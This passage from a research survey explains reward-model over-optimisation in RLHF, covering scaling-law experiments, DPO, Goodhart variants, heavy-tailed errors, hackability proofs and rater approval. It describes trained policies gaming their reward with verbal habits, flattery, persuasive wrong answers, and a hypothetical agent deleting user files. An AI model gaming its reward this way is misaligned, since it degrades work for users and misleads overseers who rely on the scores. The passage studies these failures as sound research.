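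For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.36. Past the peak, this curve falls more gently than the best-of-n curve. At twice the peak's value of d, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of 0 whatever the coefficients, while the reinforcement-learning formula still gives 61% of the maximum. But in practice it is much easier to go far past the peak with reinforcement learning, because each extra update takes about as much compute as the last. The reinforcement-learning formula also can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

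Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new results fell close to the formula's prediction. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β moves the peak a long way. In the invented example, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

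Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. A model that gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.693. The loss on test pairs was 0.686 after training once on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after training four times on the same 2,000, and 0.655 after training once on 8,000 different comparisons.

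When Gao and colleagues replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL. They had expected the more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same as the smaller policy's. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two policy sizes, both small by current standards. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for policies that could.

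Their formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of the gain from collecting fresh comparisons. If developers retrain the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, the predicted gold reward rises by βd ln k. In the example with β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the original 1.36. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β as the original and that the distances from successive rounds simply add up. The team did not test the estimate.

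### The KL penalty and the limits of KL as a measure

Most of these reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various sizes, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but stopping an unpenalised run at that KL would have given the same gold reward. At any given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalised ones but no higher gold rewards.

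Lambert instead holds that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. The experiment by Gao and colleagues does not settle the disagreement, because they suspected that their result was sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also restrains each update in its own way, which slowed the growth of the KL even without an explicit penalty. If their result holds, a penalty helps only when the policy settles near the peak in true quality, and a developer needs some measure of true quality to find it.

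KL from the starting policy works well enough for comparing the amount of optimisation within a single method, but not between methods. A policy at 10 nats has not necessarily undergone more optimisation than one at 6 if different methods produced them. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL grows roughly as the square of the number of updates, and Gao and colleagues found that this method needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise.

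KL also counts changes that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with a certain harmless phrase, and the new policy opens every answer with it but is otherwise unchanged. The KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the 5.9 nats for picking the best of a thousand answers. A dangerous change can produce very little KL. If the reference policy gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times and the new policy gives it once in a thousand, the KL is only about 0.013 nats.

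Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of against KL. On that scale, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but eventually reached a higher peak gold reward.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the formula for data that the earlier experiment lacked. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. A policy then uses the results to pick a relevant response, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that has no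 information about the rewards. On average, its gain over the reference policy can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof gives two upper limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies. One limit depends on the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average gain is zero. After a shift of K nats, an inequality from information theory then caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This cap is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

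The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Picking any other response gains nothing on average, because the comparisons carry no information about it. So at best the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 ln N).

Logarithms grow slowly, so extra data raises the ceiling very little. With p = 1, the data-limited ceiling is about 5.2σ for 300,000 comparisons and about 5.6σ for 3 million, so ten times the data raises it by 8%. The KL at which data becomes the limiting factor rises from 13.3 to 15.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can support a gain within a constant factor of the ceiling.

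Once the KL divergence passes the data limit, the upper bound on true quality stops rising. This rules out further gains but doesn't imply that quality will fall. Whether it falls depends on how the reward model errs on the responses it scores highest.

The team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold reward. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the sampled responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

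For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a straight-line fit to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, ln M fit very slightly better than √(ln M) for this proxy. With clean labels, √(ln M) had a small but statistically significant advantage for the larger proxies. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but ten proxies per fit are barely enough to distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

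These results also overstate what a developer could achieve, because the team used the gold reward to find the best n. The test prompts were new, so the gains came from the proxies' ability to generalise to responses they hadn't seen. The theory doesn't explain how they generalise and represents that ability with a single number, p. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the law more than the explanation behind it. The experiment also used no human judges and did not update a policy through training.

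### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It scores a response y with the same formula that Christian and colleagues used to recover a reward from two policies, λ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is now the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy. Training adjusts the policy until these scores predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. One might hope that this avoids over-optimisation, because there is no separate reward model to exploit.

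Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used each method to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse on the rest.

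The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results do not show which of the two is right. *RePO* (2025), which introduces a method that needs no reference policy, reports a similar fit with KL replaced by the average gap between the policy's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. It also uses GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

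The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest was the least prone to it. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models had been more robust in the earlier experiments too. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO or SLiC. Adjusting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so padding can't be the whole explanation.

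Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, where one person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody judged the third. Because the DPO loss depends only on how the first two compare with each other, a policy that splits its probability equally between them minimises the loss, but so does a policy that, in the limit, puts all its probability on the third. In a simplified model of text generation, they saw all three methods shift probability towards sequences that did not appear in the preference data.

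### Human judgements, newer models and longer conversations

In all these experiments, a model measured quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies were synthetic in this way, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. Its own more realistic test used GPT-4o to imitate human judges.

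Human ratings do support the early part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gradually shifted weight towards the items with high proxy scores and calculated the change in average human rating. For small shifts, they prove that the gain is approximately

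Ad + Bd²

which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a perfect correlation, Ad is exactly the σ√(2K) ceiling found by Aouad and colleagues, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is half that.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70%. Using both coefficients gave smaller errors than using A alone. But they checked only shifts of up to 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2, so their data can't show where human ratings would peak or whether they would fall. In a small DPO experiment scored by a reward model, the actual gain was about half the idealised gain at the same KL.

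Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a human preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The second reward model is a check on errors that came from the first model's half of the data, but any mistake common to the raters would affect both models.

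Newer models show the same rise and fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges to choose the better of two drafts. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 on a chess-style Elo scale, then fell to 501 by step 460. In an otherwise similar run, whose judge had received no special training, the rating was 542 at that step.

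The run that fell to 501 used a judge that reasoned before each verdict. At every size, reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. As with conventional reward models, a judge's benchmark accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained against it. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones continued to help even when they were bigger than the policy. These results depend on the gold judge, which agreed with Reddit voters on 79% of pairs of human-written stories and may be less reliable on stories written by a policy.

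Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report an experiment closer to ordinary practice in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for counselling against a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward score rose steadily over 200 training steps, but the policy's score on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, graded by a language model, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By the end, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay".

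Most of the damage was to style. Between the peak and the last part of training, the score for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A parallel experiment on creative writing used a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The external score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Someone who read only one of these stories might not notice the problem.

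Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Optimising against it produced the same rise and fall in true quality, mostly through new habits.

Unit tests measure the quality of code without depending on anyone's preferences. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used language models as judges to select the best of 16 programs, and unit tests to determine whether programs were correct. For the selected programs, the judges' scores overstated correctness by 0.38 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge and by 0.52 with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge. Changing one word in the instructions shifted some other judges from scoring too strictly to strongly overrating programs. These results come from prompted judges, not reward models fitted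 to human comparisons, and they cover only n = 16, so they don't show how scores and correctness change as n increases.

Of these experiments, the closest to an agent's work is a second counselling run by Baldo and colleagues, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the conversation so far as context, so it could penalise repetition. Benchmark quality still rose and then fell. An agent that uses tools for fifty steps is very different from a four-reply conversation, and the fitted curves do not extend to that case in any obvious way. The KL of a whole trajectory is the sum of the average KL at each step, so 0.25 nats per step comes to 12.5 nats over fifty steps, twice the KL at the best-of-n peak in the invented example. Whether quality would peak earlier or later than that depends on how the agent's changed actions affect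 the situations it meets next, which an experiment on single responses can't measure.

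## Why a small average error can produce a bad optimum

The experiments on over-optimisation show true quality rising and then falling, but they don't show how a mostly accurate score can lead a policy so far wrong. A small invented example illustrates the basic mechanism. An agent can take any of 1,000 actions, and the reference policy picks each equally often. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them at 1, but it scores the last at 10 when its true value is 0. The average error under the reference policy is only 10/1,000, or 0.01, yet a policy that maximises the score always takes the worthless action.

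The reference policy earned an average true reward of 0.999, and the optimised policy earns 0. The reward model is unchanged, but its average error rose from 0.01 to 10 because optimisation shifted the distribution of actions towards the one that the model overrates. A developer who checked 500 randomly chosen actions before training would have had a 61% chance of missing the error.

Weaker optimisation does less damage. Best-of-16 returns the bad action 1.6% of the time, while best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, halving the penalty per nat from λ = 2 to λ = 1 raises the bad action's probability from 8% to 89%.

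### Low training error and high regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their ICML paper, ask when a low training error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, the true reward lost by following it instead of the best available policy, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it, a policy that is exactly optimal for the learned reward has regret below a chosen limit L. The error is measured as a fraction of the true reward's range.

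Their first result sounds reassuring. If the training distribution gives every action in every situation some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. A sufficient condition is

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range J / range R) × min D × L

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, range J is the spread of total true reward across policies, and range R is the spread of true reward across single actions. The term min D is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the training distribution. The worked case has only one situation, so the condition reduces to ε < 0.0007 × L. Even ruling out a total loss (L = 1) would require an average error 14 times smaller than the reward model's 0.01.

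Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so it can't be loosened much. A language model has so many possible responses that the rarest has a tiny probability, and no realistic amount of training would bring the average error below that level.

They also prove a converse. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the actions it takes have a total probability below ε under that distribution. A reward model can then overrate only those actions with almost no effect on its average error. Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. Harmful instructions written with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever appear in the training data, so the reward model could score them highly and still have a low training error.

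Choosing the training data more carefully does not always help. Suppose there are 100 bad policies that take entirely different actions, such as giving harmful answers in 100 different styles. Under any training distribution, at least one policy's actions have a total probability of 1% or less, so every distribution is unsafe if ε is 0.01.

A similar theorem covers RLHF with a KL penalty. It applies if every prompt has at least one bad response that is sufficiently improbable under the reference policy. A reward model can then predict people's choices between the reference policy's responses almost perfectly, while the policy that maximises the modelled reward minus the penalty still has high regret.

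The exact solution shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the reference policy gives a certain bad response once in a billion times. For the optimised policy to give it 90% of the time, the response has to score only 2.3 points above the others. If the response were a thousand times rarer, it would need another 0.7 points, but it would contribute several hundred times less to the average error. In general, making a bad response rarer reduces its contribution to the average error almost proportionally, while raising the score it needs to overcome the penalty only logarithmically.

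These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They also prove that a small enough average error guarantees an improvement on the reference policy, unless that policy is already optimal under the penalty. The theorems show that a low average error does not guarantee safety, but they don't measure how often training goes wrong.

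### Four Goodhart effects

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is more familiar as the statement that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind such failures.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from ordinary noise. Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where the true reward V and the error X are independent and both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because V and X have the same distribution, they have the same expected value once U is known. The two expected values must add up to U, so

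E[V | U] = U/2

If the true score V and the error X have equal variance, a response with a proxy score U of 4 has an expected true score of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, error. In general, the expected true score is U multiplied by var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)). If the true score has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3, the expected true score for the same response is only 1.

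This effect makes the expected true reward lower than a high proxy score, but it can't make the expected true reward fall as selection gets stronger. In the example, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected true reward, however high the score already is. Independent normal noise therefore can't account for the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental, because no inexact measure avoids it. The 2019 paper *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to correct, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged if every score is equally noisy, but can change it if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 predicts a true reward of 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance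 of 0.25 predicts 2.4, so the response with the lower score is the better choice.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it does in ordinary cases. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose the quality of an answer is w − w²/10, where w is its length in hundreds of words, and all the training answers are 100 to 200 words long. A straight line fits that range to within 0.03 points, but it keeps rising as answers get longer. At 1,000 words the line predicts a quality of 7.2, but the true quality is 0. The best length is actually 500 words, which nothing in the training data indicates.

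The other cause is a change in the system or in how people measure it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Someone who has learned the correct relationship between readings and damage in ordinary weather will misjudge the damage from a storm. Extremal errors can greatly reduce true reward, as in the worked case, where a score of 1 is always right and a score of 10 is always wrong.

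**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it a sign of the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' recorded grades without teaching them anything. Gao and colleagues put a reward model's bias towards length in this category if longer answers are better only because they tend to be more informative. They expect it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

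Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an intervention, which suggests a difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the reference policy, and the longer ones among these are more informative on average. Reinforcement learning can change length directly, so it can break the link between length and information that made the reward model's shortcut work.

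**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals. In one story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In a second form of the problem, an agent knows in advance which measure someone will select on and makes its own aims correlate with high values of that measure. Under the other mechanisms, errors come from the data and the model, but an adversary looks for errors or creates them, so the measure's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform. A trained policy would be such an adversary if it had learned its own goal and could work out how its grader scores its work.

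### When extreme errors are common

Independent noise can also ruin a proxy if very large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger.

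*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same question for RLHF with a KL penalty. As before, U = V + X, where X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) as t grows, for every positive a. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a power law is heavy-tailed.

For example, let the probability that the error exceeds t be 1/t² for every t above 1. Under the reference policy, errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses. A new policy raises their total probability to 0.1% and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities. Since each of these errors is above 10,000, the change raises the mean proxy reward by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The KL divergence is

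0.001 ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.01 nats

Larger errors allow the same gain with even less KL divergence. A policy that gives errors above 1 million a total probability of one in 100,000 also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their mean by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

About 99.9% of the first policy's responses are like the reference policy's, so average true reward hardly changes unless true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach any chosen mean proxy reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. They extend this to models that write text one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. If true reward is light-tailed, its average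 approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proof does not assume that error and true reward are independent.

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is stronger than the theorem, which shows that optimisation can leave true reward no better than at the start, not that true reward must get worse. It also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve true reward.

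Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. They consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it gives responses that exploit an error, and the size of the errors it exploits. When the proxy reward is already large, exploiting more extreme errors while letting ordinary quality fall raises the proxy reward more than the alternatives do for the same KL divergence. They offer this as a toy model and do not prove it.

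Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed result but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is profit and therefore heavy-tailed. If its developers cap the reward for extreme profits and losses, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one when both are beyond the cap.

Light-tailed errors give a much better result. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then average true reward grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty. Error tails also matter if an optimiser instead accepts any response that scores above a threshold and the errors are independent of true reward. Raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to its original level if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true reward, but average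 true reward keeps growing if the errors' tails are thinner than an exponential's.

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings were light-tailed.

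Random sampling seldom finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these sequences in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, a very small gain for so much divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model's error. The tests also covered just two models, both small by current standards.

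Given these findings, light-tailed, independent errors should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true reward, and they give an example in which this dependence changes the result. In the example, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward.

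The average true reward is 0.57 among responses with a proxy score of at least 2, but 0.34 among those with a score of at least 3. Excellent responses get accurate scores, but mediocre ones are so much more common that the few that happen to be overrated outnumber the excellent ones at the top. Selecting for a higher proxy score can therefore lower true reward even when the errors have no heavy tail and no average bias. The errors of real reward models probably do depend on quality, since any feature they overrate, such as confident wording, can also make an answer worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the law without the independence assumption.

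### When the reward leaves something out

True value can also fall far below its starting level, because raising the score may use up something the score doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent whose reward covers only some of the attributes a person values. The person always wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

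Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents limited attention and screen space. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table follows one possible path from invented starting values, with no attribute allowed below zero.

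| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low and a small sacrifice in other attributes raises them a lot. Near the end, gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy reward reduces diversity and well-being by 2 points. The reward is correct about the attributes it includes and fails only because it omits diversity and well-being.

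Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. True value falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. The first condition holds, for example, when costs and benefits add up across attributes and each attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resource. Optimisation over a short period can still help if the reward covers the attributes that currently matter most and the agent wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend revising the reward as conditions change.

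A learned reward model can accidentally leave out things people care about. If no agent in the training comparisons ever deleted a user's files, the reward model can't learn from those comparisons that keeping the files matters. An agent short of disk space might then gain reward by deleting them. However, the theorem assumes that the reward doesn't depend at all on the omitted attributes, and a reward model built on a language model may have learned something about them from other text.

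### Rewards that optimisation could never exploit

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether an imperfect reward can be completely safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank at least two policies in opposite orders. If the pair is unhackable, increasing the average proxy reward cannot reduce the average true reward.

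"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates its definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed list of rooms. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, a list with a higher proxy reward than another never has a lower true reward.

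That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finite numbers of states and actions. They prove that in every such environment, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

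The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. Slightly changing the action probabilities can change which of two nearly tied policies scores higher, so two reward functions that really disagree will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic. If there are only finitely many policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. But language models sample words with probabilities that can vary continuously, so the negative result is the relevant one for them.

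Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and can't be safely optimised. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before release. Their conclusion depends on their definition of hackability, which they admit may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if switching to a policy it prefers could lower the true reward by only a millionth, or if no training process would ever make that switch. The definition also covers proxies that undervalue some brilliant behaviour the agent would never have discovered. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The test applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and such a proxy is hackable if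 maximising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

### Why true reward turns down partway

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why improvement comes before decline. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. Each reward function therefore points in a fixed direction through the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a region of this space with flat sides and corners.

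In a simplified case, an assistant's behaviour varies in only two ways, how often it completes its task and how often it flatters the user. Each frequency can be anything from 0 to 1. The proxy reward and the true reward both give 1 for a completed task, but the proxy gives 0.5 for flattery and the true reward gives −0.5. Both frequencies start at 0.5, so the true reward starts at 0.25.

The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to increase task completion twice as quickly as flattery. When completion reaches its maximum of 1, flattery has reached 0.75 and the true reward has risen to 0.625. After that, only more flattery can raise the proxy reward, and as flattery rises to 1, the true reward falls to 0.5. It falls because the policy has run out of changes that raise both rewards, not because the reward function has changed or developed a new error.

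A policy with many actions meets many such boundaries and may change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues explain that a decline in the true reward is less likely when the proxy reward points in a similar direction. A decline becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because later boundaries tend to leave less room for gains in the proxy's original direction.

Experiments tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second, randomly generated one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were artificial, this frequency is weak evidence of how often a learned reward model would fail, but it shows that a decline is common, though not inevitable. Stopping at a point calculated from the angle between the two rewards prevented every decline,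 but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

### What an actual optimiser has to find

These results rest on different assumptions about the optimiser. Fluri and colleagues assume that training finds an exactly optimal policy, with or without a penalty. Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors and a KL penalty also concerns exact optima. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow any method that eventually raises the proxy reward to its maximum, or increases it without limit. Skalse and colleagues assume no particular optimiser, because they ask only whether a harmful improvement exists. Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows the steepest route upwards, so their account applies to policies still far from optimal.

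In actual training, a policy has to sample an error before it can exploit it. In the worked case, a policy trained with GRPO in groups of eight would sample the bad action in about 8 of the first 1,000 groups. In every other group, all eight scores are equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. When the bad action appears, its normalised score is 2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others. Every update that changes the policy therefore makes the bad action more likely, and the policy then samples it more often.

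If the bad action instead had a probability of one in a billion, it would appear about once in 125 million groups, and training would probably never sample it. So rarity protects a policy from some of the errors that ruin an ideal optimum. The protection is weaker if milder versions of the same error also score well, because each update can then make the next, more extreme version common enough to sample. It is also weaker for an agent that plans, because the agent may find a rare action by searching for high scores before ever taking it.

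## Training on the approval of raters and users

Most of the errors described so far are gaps between a reward model's scores and people's judgements. Even a reward model that exactly predicted the probability of a rater approving each answer would reproduce its raters' mistakes. A policy could raise its score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Let q be the share of answers that are correct, a the rate at which raters approve correct answers, and f the rate at which they approve wrong ones. The average reward is then

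qa + (1 − q)f

Suppose a policy answers half of all questions correctly (q = 0.5), and raters approve 80% of its correct answers (a = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (f = 0.4). Raters then approve 60% of answers overall. Getting ten more answers in every hundred right raises approval to 64%, while instead making wrong answers convincing enough to raise f to 0.5 brings it to 65%. Approval rises with q at a rate of a − f, so improving correctness adds less approval as wrong answers become more convincing. If f is 0.7, ten more correct answers in every hundred add only one percentage point. Approval rises with f at a rate of 1 − q, so persuasion raises approval most on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are often also hard for raters to check.

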